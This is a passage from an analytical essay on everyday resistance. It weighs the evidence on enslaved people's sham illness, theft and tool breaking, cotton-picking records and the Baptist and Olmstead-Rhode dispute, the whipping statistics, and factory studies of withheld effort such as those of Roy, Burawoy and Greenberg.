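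Some slaves certainly did pretend to be ill. One woman was excused from all work on her plantation for more than two years because she seemed to be dying of consumption. The overseer then discovered that she had been making dresses and hats for the other Black women in the neighbourhood. She stopped coughing blood after her owner hired her out to a fashionable dressmaker the next year.

Owners and overseers also mistook real illness for shamming. An overseer told one of Olmsted's acquaintances about a man who said he was too ill to work. The overseer looked at his tongue, found it clean, beat him and sent him to the field. Two days later the man was dead. The overseer regretted losing a slave worth eight hundred dollars and said he no longer forced people to work when they claimed to be ill. His employer had adopted the same policy, reasoning that a day's rest would probably do the slave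 good either way. Both men had decided that they couldn't tell who was shamming and that a wrong guess could be costly. Slaves who were shamming benefited from this caution, which existed only because others really were sick.

The same employer told Olmsted about a man he had hired out to a railway contractor. The man left the camp, told people at an inn that he was sick and going home, and ended up in jail. His owner was sure he was pretending and had the sheriff give him purgatives and very little food. After a week the man announced that he was well and wanted something to eat. The owner took this as proof that he had been pretending, but a sick man who had gone hungry for a week might have said the same thing.

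Feigned ignorance is harder still to identify. A gentleman told Olmsted about a master who had asked a clergyman to reform a slave's morals. The slave asked whether the Bible promised salvation to people who believed and were baptised. The clergyman said it did and tried to explain the passage, but the slave kept interrupting to say he had done both and there was no use talking. The gentleman thought this showed how badly Black Baptists understood doctrine. The man is at least as likely to have understood the clergyman and not wanted to change his habits.

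Robinson's *Day-to-Day Resistance* quotes a Georgia planter who complained that slaves were so deceitful he had never been able to make out the character of a single one. If he was right, planters' letters are poor evidence of what slaves thought, including those that describe them as contented.

### "Taking" and "stealing"

Virginians told Olmsted that slaves everywhere on the plantations believed the product of labour belonged to whoever had done the work. Slaves therefore called it "taking" when they helped themselves to their master's goods, and they did not think less of anyone for it. They called it "stealing" to take from anyone else, especially each other, and considered that a disgrace.

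As an example, a lady told him that she had suspected a devout housemaid of stealing some trinkets. The maid denied it, even after wearing them openly to church, until a search turned them up in her pockets. When the mistress lectured her on lying and theft, the maid replied that she had done nothing wicked. An old woman whom the town's Black churchgoers respected had taught her that it was always right for them to take any of white people's blessings that the Lord put in their way. White clergymen taught the reverse. In a sermon, Bishop Meade of Virginia told slaves that any wrong they did to their masters was a wrong against God himself.

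Thomas Jefferson, himself a slaveholder, understood the slaves' reasoning. He wrote that a man whom no property law protects will probably feel less bound by laws that protect other people's property. He asked whether a slave might not "justifiably take a little from one who has taken all from him". Genovese describes another argument, which relied on the master's own law. If a slave was the master's property, then a slave who ate the master's pig had only converted one kind of property into another.

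The distinction between taking from a master and stealing from another slave helps us judge intent. A thief who acted only from hunger would take food wherever it was easiest to get, and a neighbour's cabin was probably easier to rob than the master's storehouse. If slaves generally spared each other, as Olmsted's informants said, many of them were acting on a belief about what their master owed them. This is better evidence than the Malaysian joke about stolen rice being charity, because it covers thefts that people condemned as well as those they excused. But Olmsted heard this from white people and did not count thefts of either kind.

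Some former slaves gave a simpler explanation. They regarded stealing food as a necessity when rations were too small, according to the National Humanities Center's introduction to a collection of their recollections. A woman could take food both because she was hungry and because she believed she had earned it. She is resisting, in Scott's sense, if she means to claim what she is owed, whether or not she is also hungry.

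### Short absences and private laughter

Running away is much easier to document than shamming, because owners knew when a slave was missing and usually recorded it. Many absences were short. An old man told Egypt that slaves who refused to let their masters whip them would hide in the woods and come home at night to eat. Some runaways went back because they were tired of the woods or starving, but the most common reason was fear of capture. A master might also send word to a good worker that he could return without punishment.

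The people Egypt interviewed had known fifty slaves who "wouldn't take a whippin". Thirty-five ran away, often after fighting an overseer. Nine beat the overseer or master, and three killed the overseer. These numbers can't show how common such people were, because an old person is more likely to remember a neighbour who fought the overseer than the many who did not. But they do show what led many of them to run away. A slave who left after a beating, or to avoid one, was objecting to something specific, and his master might have to bargain to get him back.

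Camp argued that short absences mattered especially to enslaved women, who had children to look after and rarely fled for good. They went to the woods for a few days, or to a forbidden party for a night, then returned to the field. Their owners lost some labour, partly because the women were short of sleep, and some control over where people went. The women who went to parties may mostly have wanted to dance, so a party fits Scott's definition of resistance less clearly than flight from a whipping does.

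Cartwright attributed most running away to disease, but the treatment he recommended suggests he partly understood that slaves had reasons to run. He told planters to find out why a slave was dissatisfied and remove the cause, and to whip only those who were sulky for no reason. Olmsted thought running away came from a natural instinct for freedom.

Evidence of what slaves said among themselves comes almost entirely from former slaves. One, quoted by Robinson, recalled that when a white person died, the slaves stood around pretending to cry and then agreed outside that the dead man was on his way to hell. Another remembered an old man called Uncle Albert who fell to the floor sobbing at a death in the white family, then laughed helplessly as soon as nobody was looking. These accounts match Scott's description of a hidden transcript almost exactly. They are strong evidence against Phillips's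 portrayal of slaves as contented, and against real docility in those particular people. But the pretense took nothing from the master, since he had never had their affection.

Robinson adds that slaves sang songs with double meanings, some about violence or escape, in front of their masters. A song about heaven can be about the North or only about heaven. Telling which requires the singers' own explanations, and even then one singer may have meant something different from the person next to her.

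### The broken hoe

Lists of everyday resistance under slavery nearly always include breaking tools. Robinson mentions it, as does a reviewer of Camp's book, although Camp never does. Paterson noticed the reviewer's mistake and looked for evidence of tool breaking by following every footnote he could find. All but two led back to the Bauers or Stampp.

The Bauers relied on five passages in Olmsted, some of which quoted Cartwright, and on one from an 1853 book by C. G. Parsons. Parsons wrote that planters issued heavy hoes and justified them by claiming that slaves would smash a lighter Northern hoe on the first root or stone. The Bauers wrote that it was hard to tell how much of the careless work was indifference and how much was deliberate. They attributed the slaves' conduct mainly to indifference, though later historians cited them as if they had found sabotage.

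Stampp used Cartwright and two of the same passages from Olmsted. He claimed that slaves did at least part of the damage deliberately, "as more than one master suspected". Paterson objects that these masters were one crank physician who blamed a disease. This is a little unfair to Stampp, because Cartwright also reported that overseers thought the damage intentional. Paterson also gives too little weight to Olmsted's statement that slaves disliked new implements and would do their best to break any that were forced on them. But Olmsted gave no example of this, and he attributed the broken implements he had seen himself to "careless usage".

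The two exceptions add little. Genovese quoted a newspaper editor who wrote in 1849 that slaves broke more farm tools than five times as many white labourers would. The editor had made no comparison and attributed the breakage to race. John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger, in a book on runaways, wrote that slaves sabotaged equipment and broke implements. Their footnote cites four petitions to state legislatures, two about theft and illegal trading and two about dogs that had killed livestock.

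Bad tools could explain the breakages just as well. Genovese found that Northern manufacturers made inferior tools for the Southern market, and that planters preferred whatever was cheapest. On many plantations the hoe also had to serve as pick, spade, shovel and plough, and Olmsted once saw someone dig a grave with a hoe. One slave said his master prepared the fields with hoes instead of ploughs because horses cost more to keep than Black people did.

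Planters answered that they bought clumsy tools because slaves broke good ones, but one of Olmsted's own visits makes that hard to accept as a general rule. He describes a Virginia farm where slaves did all the work and harvested the wheat with two makes of reaping machine, both far more delicate than a hoe. The owner preferred one make partly because his slave blacksmith could repair it more easily. The owner complained that slaves were careless and wasteful, but he evidently trusted them with expensive machinery.

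Paterson also looked for the cost of broken tools in hundreds of pages of estate records from Upson County, Georgia, and found almost no charges for mending or replacing hoes. One farm's blacksmith bill for 1848, which totaled $36.36, included 25 cents for mending two weeding hoes and another 25 cents for mending some pot hooks and a pot rack. He remarks that if broken tools prove sabotage, there was as much of it in the kitchen as in the fields. The check is useful but limited, since it covers one county, and a plantation with its own blacksmith would not have received a bill.

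Paterson's arguments from motive are weaker. He says that slaves had reason to fear their master's bankruptcy, because he might then sell them away from their families, and that they needed hoes for their own gardens. But a broken hoe would not have bankrupted a master, and slaves could break a hoe in the master's field and still take good care of one in their own gardens.

### What missing evidence can prove

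Slaves who broke hoes on purpose would have made it look like an accident, so nobody would have recorded it. Because the records would look the same whether or not slaves broke tools on purpose, they can't count as evidence that slaves did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that deliberate breaking was common. If it was common and well hidden, there might be a 95 percent chance that planters' records would contain no clear case. If it was rare, that chance might be 99 percent. After searching the records and finding no clear case, the person should lower the estimate from 30 to 29 percent. Even perfect concealment would leave the estimate at 30 percent, not raise it. Appealing to concealment can protect the idea from disproof, but other evidence is needed to make it probable.

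Concealment also explains less than it seems to. A slave could hide his reason for breaking a hoe, but he couldn't hide the broken hoe from an owner who had to mend or replace it. Paterson's repair bills are therefore useful evidence of breakage, even though they can't reveal anyone's motive. Former slaves also had little reason to hide deliberate breakage from a sympathetic interviewer sixty years later. One man told Egypt that a group of slaves had pushed an overseer into a fire and burned him to death, and that nobody had ever found out. People willing to disclose a killing were unlikely to have kept quiet about a broken hoe. Yet Paterson points out that George Rawick, who knew the Federal Writers' Project interviews intimately, wrote twenty-four pages on resistance without mentioning slaves who broke anything.

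Some slaves probably did break tools on purpose, and former slaves may have thought broken hoes too dull to mention, but nobody has shown that the practice was common. The evidence is better for faked repairs, sham illness and "taking", because in those cases slaves took trouble to deceive the master, were caught doing well what they had claimed they couldn't do, or gave their own reasons for what they did.

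### Whether everything was resistance

By the end of the twentieth century, many historians treated almost anything slaves did for themselves as resistance. The historian Walter Johnson emphasised individual acts of resistance in his first book but changed course four years later, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2018). His *On Agency* (2003) attacked the common ambition to "give the slaves back their agency", meaning their capacity to act and choose for themselves.

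He argued that historians had failed to distinguish between slaves' humanity, their ability to act on their own decisions, and some slaves' resistance to slavery. If acting for oneself is what makes a person human, and if slavery denied that slaves were human, then anything a slave chose to do starts to look like resistance. But slaves who informed on their neighbours were also making choices. So were slaves who fell in love, and treating their love as resistance reduces it to a response to their owners. Robinson does something close to this when, writing about resistance, he includes a letter in which Harriet Newby told her husband how much she wanted to see him. Nothing he quotes from the letter is about her owner's claims.

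Johnson also thought the word "agency" implied free people making independent choices, an idea that thinkers had first defined by contrast with slavery. He suspected that historians who announced that slaves were human were mostly reassuring themselves that they weren't racists.

Johnson wanted historians to keep studying resistance, but he complained that they called small acts an "implicit threat" to slavery without explaining how they could become an explicit one. He distinguished breaking a tool from leading a rebellion, as Nat Turner did in Virginia in 1831. Of the small acts, tool-breaking has the weakest evidence. Genovese had argued that small acts strengthened slavery, because they made it seem a quarrel with one master and used up anger that might have gone into revolt. Johnson replied that people learned whom they could trust by covering for a friend, sharing stolen food or feeding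 a runaway, and that any larger revolt would have needed that trust. This is plausible, and anyone who fed a runaway had to trust his neighbours. But it shows only that small acts could have prepared people for revolt, and such trust was also useful to people who never meant to rebel.

Later historians have disagreed about how much of the older work Johnson's criticism applies to. Manisha Sinha, replying to a later essay of his, pointed out that radical Black scholars had written about resistance as well as oppression, and had little need to persuade themselves that slaves were human. Satia (2024), in *The Forgotten Dreams of History-from-Below*, traces "agency" to mid-twentieth-century anticolonial thinkers who were challenging the idea of the isolated, self-directing individual, and argues that later academic writers often lost that meaning. If she is right, Johnson's complaint applies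 better to the later books than to the earlier ones. Winant (2024), in *Longing and Hope and Sadness and Anger*, agrees with Johnson's main point that people's capacity to act doesn't exist apart from the society that forms them.

Calling everything resistance makes the word useless for distinguishing one act from another. Schiller (2009), in *Selling Themselves*, complains that historians apply it to everything from slaves' trading and medicine to infanticide. He cites David Brion Davis, who thought the emphasis on resistance made it almost impossible to explain how two or three white men could control a hundred or more slaves on an isolated plantation. He also cites Edward Baptist, who worried that praising resisters makes people who merely survived look like failures. Delia Garlic, a former slave quoted by the National Humanities Center, recalled that she and others had just prayed for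 strength to endure and had expected to die in bondage.

Schiller prefers to talk about strategies for survival, which could include both defiance and compliance. His best evidence is letters that slaves wrote to their owners. In 1853 an enslaved woman named Virginia wrote to Rice Ballard, a slave trader who had become a planter. She had two children by his business partner and was expecting a third, and the partner's wife had insisted that the two men sell them all. Virginia praised Ballard's sympathy for people in distress and begged him not to separate her from her children. She promised to work her fingers off to buy them, but Ballard turned her down. Schiller argues that such humility was more than an act she could drop afterwards, since obedience was all she had to offer that Ballard couldn't simply take. Scott might say instead that her letter was only the public transcript, and Virginia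 may well have despised Ballard.

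## What plantation accounts can measure

Planters' complaints and former slaves' memories suggest that many slaves held back work, but not how much their owners lost as a result. On cotton plantations, overseers weighed what each person picked each day of the harvest and wrote it down. Hundreds of these record books survive, and they contain the best numbers available on how much slaves produced. But estimating the losses from resistance would also require knowing how much each person could have picked, which the books don't record.

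### What the books recorded

Planters could buy printed cotton account books by the 1810s. Thomas Affleck, a nurseryman and farm journalist, published the most popular one in 1847 and soon offered versions for plantations of up to 40, 80 and 120 slaves. The book had columns for each person's daily picking and forms for births, deaths, tools and the slaves' monetary value. Overseers also noted bad weather, half days and work assignments. At the Eustatia plantation in Mississippi, two pages for one week in October 1860 record about 260 weights of picked cotton for 54 people.

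J. W. Monett, a Mississippi doctor, described in the 1830s how overseers used the picking weights. After the weighing, the overseer called out anyone who had brought in less than their usual quantity. The person could offer an explanation, and if the overseer rejected it, he gave them ten, twenty or fifty lashes. Because the overseer compared each picker's work with that picker's own past work, people had reason not to show how fast they could pick.

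In *Accounting for Slavery*, Rosenthal (2018) treats plantation accounts as tools of control. She argues that planters practised an early form of scientific management and experimented on slaves by moving them between crops and planning their meals and lodging. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, objects that planters often left the accounting forms blank and seldom used them consistently to raise output.

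Some planters wanted account books mainly to check on their overseers. In 1834 President Andrew Jackson learned that his Tennessee plantation had produced at most 120,000 pounds of unginned cotton, when he had expected at least 180,000. He told his son to start a cotton book recording each hand's daily picking and to hold the overseer responsible for its accuracy. Without daily figures, Jackson could hardly tell whether to blame the slaves, the overseer or his own forecast for the shortfall.

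The figures also depended on who did the counting. In *Disciplining Industrial Slaves in the Old South*, Starobin quotes a North Carolina fishery owner who wanted someone dependable to count his barrel staves because he suspected that the slaves who cut them would report more than they had made.

### Four times as much cotton

Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, collected records from 142 plantations for 1801 to 1862, with 704,800 daily entries covering about 6,200 people. Most of these people picked upland cotton, the main crop away from the coast. The trend line for upland cotton rises just over fourfold, from 28.1 pounds per picker per day in 1801 to 114.2 pounds in 1862. After adjustments for crew size, sex, season and region, the increase is a little more than threefold.

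The early figures come from few records, since only 31 of the 509 plantation harvests date from before 1820. Even so, three-quarters of the plantations in the 1850s and early 1860s had higher picking rates than any plantation recorded before 1820.

Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the increase to new varieties of cotton. Mexican cotton, which spread in the 1820s, had large bolls whose fibre hung out, so people could pick it faster. Their most direct evidence comes from Lewis Stirling's plantation in Louisiana, where in 1847 slaves spent four of 86 picking days on a variety called Mastodon. The same 58 people picked 32 percent more on those days, after adjusting for the time of season. Harsher driving is unlikely to explain an increase limited to the days they picked Mastodon, though four days is a small sample and the Mastodon may have grown in a better field.

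On another Louisiana plantation, Oakland, slaves picked an average of 74 pounds a day in the Octobers of 1811 to 1817. Over two days in October 1866, twenty freed people there averaged 157 pounds a day, about twice as much.

### Seeds or torture

Edward Baptist, a historian of slavery, accepts that picking rates rose but attributes the rise to torture. In his account, planters set each picker a minimum weight, whipped those who fell short, and raised the minimum for those who exceeded it. This forced pickers to work out for themselves how to go faster, he writes in a passage of his book reprinted in *What Historians Missed about the Baptist Kerfuffle* (2014). In *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015), he allows that better seed contributed but calls torture the "ultimate cause".

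Everyone in this dispute accepts that planters whipped people for picking too little, and Olmstead and Rhode give several examples themselves. But whipping can explain why picking rates rose over sixty years, as Baptist argues, only if it became more effective during that time. One reader who commented on his article pointed out that planters already had whips and picking books in the first decade of the nineteenth century, and found no evidence in Baptist's book of new methods of coercion or of slaves teaching each other to pick faster. Baptist replied, in a comment on *Continuing the Debate on Slavery and Capitalism* (2015), that planters adopted the system around 1800 and that it could keep pushing rates up until the 1850s.

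The amount a person picks is the most they could pick, minus whatever they hold back. If the most anyone could pick had stayed the same, harder work alone would have to explain the 4.1-fold rise. Pickers in 1801 would then have held back at least 76 percent of what they could pick, even if those in 1862 held back nothing, which is hard to believe. Baptist avoids this problem by saying that frightened pickers found faster methods, which would have raised the most they could pick. Better seed would also have raised it, and recorded weights alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

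Olmstead and Rhode tried to determine whether cotton-picking rates had risen because of new varieties or because planters had become better at driving slaves. They looked at Sea Island cotton, a different species grown along the coasts of South Carolina, Georgia and Florida. Contemporaries did not claim that new varieties had made it easier to pick, and picking rates hardly changed. Olmstead and Rhode argue that these rates should have risen too if planters had simply become better at driving slaves. Baptist replied that coastal planters organised work differently.

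### Tasks and gangs

Under the task system, common on the coast, a planter assigned each person a fixed amount of work for the day. Anyone who finished early kept the remaining time and could tend a garden or help a relative finish. Inland, people usually had to work until dark under supervision, and for some jobs they worked in gangs. Frederick Law Olmsted saw nearly two hundred field hands crossing a field in parallel lines while a driver threatened them with a whip. They did not pause even when Olmsted and others charged past on horseback.

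These arrangements gave people different reasons to resist. A gang worker gained nothing by finishing a row early, and so had reason to work as slowly as the driver would allow. Working slowly took up part of a task worker's evening, so task workers had reason to work quickly and resist any increase in the task. Baptist says that coastal slaves resisted such increases and that tasks hardly changed before emancipation. John Edwin Fripp, a South Carolina planter, complained in October 1858 that his pickers "do not go over more than a task a day", and whipped nearly all of them for it.

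If Baptist is right, picking rates on the coast may have stayed flat because slaves successfully defended a customary limit. In that case, Olmstead and Rhode's comparison can't rule out that coercion raised the rates elsewhere. One of Baptist's readers answered that upland picking rates also rose in the older seaboard states, by 1.52 percent a year compared with 2.13 percent in the newer states to the west. But that would count against Baptist only if upland planters in the older states used the task system, and he says they did not.

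His account faces better objections. According to Bunk, a history site, Olmstead and Rhode later found that picking varied from day to day across the season and did not fit a quota that planters enforced by torture. A fixed quota should have made the weights more even, though overseers could have adjusted it as the cotton ripened. The blogger Pseudoerasmus (2014), in *Baptism by Blood Cotton*, adds that average picking rates grew further apart across plantations, which makes it doubtful that planters everywhere had learned to drive slaves scientifically.

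Seed probably explains most of the increase, mainly because the same people picked more when given easier cotton. But a planter with easier cotton still had to make people pick it quickly. Rosenthal, quoted in Harvard Magazine, thinks planters wove "agricultural innovation and coercion together". Planters also forced many slaves to move west to better land. Olmstead, in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*, attributes half of the economy-wide growth in output per worker to labour moving between regions.

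### The efficiency of gang labour

The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman started a larger argument by claiming in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that slave plantations were more efficient than free farms. They compared farms by total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of land, labour and capital. If two farms use the same amounts of all three and one produces 39 percent more, its productivity is 39 percent higher.

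*Slavery in a New Light*, a review, reports a finding that Southern slave farms were 28 percent more efficient than free farms in the South. Fogel later put the advantage of gang-system plantations over free farms at 39 percent. He said that a slave in a gang produced as much in 35 minutes as a traditional farmer did in an hour. He believed that slaves worked fewer hours than free farmers but much more intensely.

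Part of the dispute was about what "efficient" means. The measure counts how many people worked but not how hard, so a planter who drives the same people harder looks more efficient even if his methods are no better. It also adds cotton, corn and pork together by their money value, so a high cotton price makes cotton plantations look more efficient even if nobody works faster.

Several economists criticized the book, including David and Temin (1974) in a long review article, *Slavery*. Gavin Wright argued that large plantations differed from small farms in soil, location and management, which made it hard to tell how much of their advantage came from size. Picking data support him. Larger crews seemed to pick more per person, but the difference disappeared when Olmstead and Rhode compared each plantation with itself in other years.

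Olmstead and Rhode also doubt that gangs mattered much to cotton. Picking was the main bottleneck, and even Fogel and Engerman agreed that slaves did it individually. The hundreds of plantation books that Olmstead and Rhode read rarely mentioned gangs in connection with picking. Any advantage from gangs would have to come mostly from planting and hoeing.

Fogel's claim about shorter hours is also doubtful. Olmstead and Rhode (2015), in *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?*, surveyed about 800 accounts by former slaves. About a quarter gave starting and finishing times, and 90 percent of those described working roughly from sunrise to sunset. This doesn't quite refute Fogel, who also took long rest breaks and free Sundays into account.

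Fogel and Engerman acknowledged that their broader interpretation of slavery relied on plausible assumptions that nobody could yet verify. One of their most disputed claims was that slaves' willing cooperation largely explained the plantations' success. The labour historian Herbert Gutman, in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (reissued 2003), attacked their book in detail, including its use of one planter's record of whippings.

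### Bennet Barrow's whippings

Barrow owned a cotton plantation in Louisiana, and his diary records 160 whippings in 1840 and 1841. Fogel and Engerman divided these among about 120 working slaves over two years and got 0.7 whippings per worker per year. They had estimated the number of workers from an inventory of Barrow's estate in 1854, when he owned 200 slaves. The 1840 census lists only 129. A San José State University account of the dispute gives the corrected rate as 1.03.

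Gutman preferred to ask how often Barrow whipped somebody. The 160 whippings in two years (730 days) average one every 4.56 days. This figure does not depend on the number of slaves.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Barrow whipped people in public and made the others watch. In a year, an average field hand could therefore expect to be whipped about once and to see someone else whipped about eighty times. The low rate is the better guide to how often a person was injured. Gutman's figure is more useful for understanding fear, because people who watched a whipping had reason to work harder themselves.

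The average is also misleading about how many people escaped whipping. Macmillan's *How Often Were Slaves Whipped?*, a textbook exercise, reports that Barrow whipped 60 of his 77 field slaves at least once. Most of the other 17 were children or pregnant women.

Fogel and Engerman thought historians had neglected rewards. Barrow did give his slaves $700 at Christmas in 1840, but in 1842 he wrote that times were too hard to give them anything beyond food and drink. The payments seem to have depended at least partly on his finances, which fits Gutman's view that Barrow did not reward work systematically.

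Nearly 80 percent of the reasons Barrow gave for whipping people concerned poor work, such as picking "very trashy cotton". Macmillan concludes that the whippings failed, because what Barrow considered bad work continued, but the diary does not show how much bad work there would have been without them. One man said he had gone blind and refused to work for months, until Barrow gave him 25 lashes and ordered him to work "Blind or not". A picking book could show how many days he missed, but not whether he could see. Barrow may also have whipped more or less than other planters did.

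### The harvest without resistance

The accounts leave little doubt that slavery remained profitable. From 1804 to 1860 the real price of a prime-age male slave rose by 1.9 percent a year, although cotton was getting cheaper. Buyers knew that slaves might work slowly, pretend to be ill or run away, and based what they paid on the earnings they still expected.

Plantation accounts record how much workers picked, not how much they could have picked, so the losses from withheld work could have been large without appearing in them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two pickers each bring in 100 pounds a day, when one could have picked 105 and the other 150. The first has withheld 5 pounds and the second 50, but their owner writes down the same weight for both. Growth in output doesn't show how much was withheld either. If pickers held back a fifth of what they could do in both 1801 and 1862,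 their recorded output would have risen by the same percentage as if they had held back nothing in either year.

Absences are easier to count, but they also leave out part of the lost output. On a Mississippi plantation belonging to John Quitman and Henry Turner, several people ran away to avoid punishment for picking too little cotton or picking cotton mixed with trash. A careful overseer would have recorded the days they missed. If he then demanded less from the others because he was afraid they would leave too, the plantation lost more output, but that further loss would not appear in his record of absences.

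The rewards that owners offered suggest what they thought they were losing. One rice miller promised an extra bushel of rice to every slave who lost no time during the milling season. He evidently believed that some were pretending to be sick. At a turpentine distillery, slaves who produced more than their required task earned an average of about $6 a year for it, so the task was less than they could do. But they may have done the extra work in their own time, in which case it doesn't show that they had been working slowly during the day.

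Comparing picking rates before and after emancipation does not show how much work slaves had been holding back. On several plantations, rates fell significantly late in the Civil War and just after it, though Olmstead and Rhode connect the postwar fall with unsettled labour markets. Even if the whole decline happened because planters could no longer whip people, it would measure only the extra work planters had got by force. The slaves could still have been holding back a good deal more.

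## Factory studies and experiments on withheld effort

A picking book shows how much cotton a slave brought in, but not how much the slave could have brought in. Researchers who study wage work have found two ways around this problem. Some took factory jobs themselves to see how much more they and their workmates might have produced. Others found employers who had given some of their workers a reason to feel cheated, and compared those workers' behavior with that of workers who had no such reason.

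Wage workers are in a different position from slaves and peasants. A machine operator risks less by withholding effort than a slave did, because a foreman who catches him loafing may fire him but will not flog him or sell his children. He can also quit over a grievance, so a researcher who studies only the people still at their machines may miss the angriest workers.

### Quotas in the machine shop

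When workers deliberately produce less than they comfortably could, sociologists call it output restriction. In *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, Mathewson (1931) studied it among people who had no union to organise it.

The sociologist Donald Roy, who introduced the 1969 reprint of Mathewson's book, worked in a machine shop that paid by the piece. In his 1952 article "Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop", he reported that the operators held back production every day. They used several methods, including keeping to a common quota, or "bogey", and goldbricking, slang for shirking.

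Both methods make sense in a shop that pays by the piece but guarantees a minimum wage. For example, a shop might pay 10 cents a piece, guarantee $8 a day, and tend to cut the rate on any job where operators earn more than $12. On an easy job, an operator who could make 160 pieces a day stops at 120, because he expects the company to cut the rate if he earns $16. On a hard job, he could make at most 70 pieces, worth $7. The company will pay him $8 either way, so he takes it easy and makes 30, again holding back 40 pieces.

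An operator who ignored the quota could lower everyone's pay, so his workmates had reason to stop him, much as Rokiah's family shunned Samat for outbidding her. Slaves had a similar reason to hide how fast they could pick cotton, since overseers compared each person's cotton with earlier weights. Roy knew how hard he himself was trying, which no overseer did, but he had to guess how hard others were trying, and he described only one shop.

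In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Michael Burawoy asked why workers worked as hard as they did, where sociologists had asked why they didn't work harder. He spent ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory, which turned out to be the one where Roy had worked thirty years earlier. *Burawoy et la théorie du procès de travail* (Calderón 2008) calls the book a classic and one of the most cited texts in contemporary sociology.

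Burawoy argued that operators treated the quota as a game. Trying to "make out", as they called it, helped the day pass and earned them respect. In the imaginary shop, an operator with an easy job could stop at 80 pieces and collect his guaranteed $8, but he continues to 120 because he wants to win as well as to earn the extra $4. He complains about slow tool deliveries and tight rates, which keep him from winning, rather than about who gets the profits. The quota stops him from making 160 pieces, but it also keeps him working after he has earned his guarantee.

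In an interview with Social Science Space, *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, Burawoy called this a "hegemonic" way of organising work, typical of advanced capitalism and especially of places with strong unions. Managers there did not have to force people to work hard because they had organised workers' consent. This kind of hegemony differs from the one Scott attacked because it doesn't require anyone to believe that the arrangement is just. An operator can think the company is robbing him and still spend all day trying to beat the rate. Evidence that operators curse the company in private, similar to what Scott found among the poor of Sedaka, would therefore not refute Burawoy.

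Burawoy's claim that the game produces consent is harder to establish. Operators may have played because they were bored and wanted the money, and might have accepted the company's authority just as readily without a game. Testing the claim would require comparing similar shops with and without one. Warehouse workers play similar games against the software that times them, often without the union protection that Burawoy thought important.

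### Working to rule

Workers can also reduce output through a work-to-rule, in which they follow every written rule and do nothing more. Production slows or stops because written instructions leave out much of what a job requires.

An operator who drills metal castings might have instructions that specify the tool, the drill speed and the inspections each piece must pass. These are written for a normal casting and a sharp drill. But some castings are harder than others, and he usually slows the drill when it starts to sound wrong. He learned this by practice and might struggle to write it down, which is why people call such skill tacit knowledge. If he keeps to the written speed, he breaks drills and spoils castings.

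He also normally ignores some rules that would slow him down. Suppose a casting takes 20 minutes to drill and 10 minutes to inspect, and the rules forbid the operator to start another until the inspector approves it. The operator usually starts the next one during the inspection and finishes three an hour. If he follows the rule, he finishes two. The assembly department then runs short of castings, and workers who haven't slowed down have to stop.

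The foreman will find it hard to punish the operator. He would have to order the operator to break a rule, and would share the blame if a bad casting got through. He can't quickly write better instructions either, because he doesn't know everything the operators have been doing.

Factories depend heavily on such unofficial arrangements. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis wrote in 1958 that workers in a shop "set things up among themselves", and he based his idea of socialism partly on what workers already did every day. An essay by Roy in *Un sociologue à l'usine*, a French collection of his work, is also about informal dealings between groups in the machine shop. Scott gives an example of this dependence in his later book *Seeing Like a State* (1998). During a long dispute at Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, workers gave up the faster procedures they had worked out themselves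 and went back to the engineers' inefficient ones.

Working to rule is a kind of false compliance, but it usually isn't everyday resistance in Scott's sense, because a union announces it and everyone knows why production has slowed. A single clerk could do the same thing quietly. Either tactic would achieve little in a job so simple that the written rules cover nearly all of it.

### A pay cut at three plants

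Roy and Burawoy saw workers holding back, but they couldn't easily show what would have happened if the company had treated its workers differently. Greenberg (1990) came closer in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, a study of three non-union plants in the American Midwest where one company made small mechanical parts. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of the plants to avoid layoffs. Greenberg had the company explain the cut well at one of these plants and badly at the other, and chose at random which plant got which explanation.

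At one plant the company's president held a ninety-minute meeting in which he apologised, showed charts of the company's cash flow, and answered questions for about an hour. At a second plant a vice-president spoke for about fifteen minutes, did not apologise, and offered to take one or two questions before he caught a plane. The lost contracts did not affect the third plant, so its workers kept their full pay and Greenberg used them as a comparison group.

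Each week, headquarters staff who did not know Greenberg's hypothesis calculated the share of tools and supplies that was unaccounted for. During the ten-week pay cut, this share was 8.9 percent at the plant where the cut was poorly explained, 5.7 percent at the plant where it was well explained, and 3.7 percent at the plant where pay had not changed. The three plants did not differ significantly before or after the cut. During the cut, 12 of the 52 workers at the plant with the poor explanation also quit, compared with one at the other two plants combined.

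Greenberg attributes the theft to a feeling of being underpaid, and his questionnaires mostly support this. Workers who had heard the poor explanation rated their pay much less fair during the cut. But theft also rose at the plant where workers had heard the good explanation and rated their pay about as fair as before, so unfairness as Greenberg measured it probably doesn't explain all the theft. Some of these workers may have needed the money, or felt more cheated than they admitted on a company questionnaire.

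The main weakness of Greenberg's study is that it had only one plant for each treatment. He analysed ten weekly figures from each plant in each period, but ten weeks of data from one plant are weak evidence of how workers at another would have behaved. If workers at the second plant already tolerated theft more, or trusted the company less, they might have stolen more after any pay cut. Greenberg acknowledges this problem. He also notes that the good explanation differed from the poor one in several ways, including the information, the apology and the rank of the speaker, so he could not tell which mattered.

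Nobody knows who took the goods or why. Greenberg did not ask the workers he studied about theft because he feared making them suspicious. Some may have wanted to use or sell what they took, while others may have wanted the company to lose it. Greenberg cites the anthropologist Gerald Mars, who found that dock workers saw theft as "a morally justified addition to wages". This view closely resembles the slaves' distinction between "taking" and "stealing".

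Later research only partly supports Greenberg. *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of employees at 18 fast-food restaurants, found that the amount of theft they reported seeing varied with how fair they thought the employer's procedures were and how wrong they considered theft to be. Their views on the fairness of their pay, or on how considerately managers treated them, did not help predict it. A study of several large convenience-store chains, summarised in the management magazine strategy+business, found that the amount of missing cash and stock did depend on how wages compared with those for the same work at similar companies nearby. This extends the evidence to long-established wages, since Greenberg measured only the effect of a sudden cut. But stores that pay more may also attract more honest applicants.

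### Tyres and bulldozers

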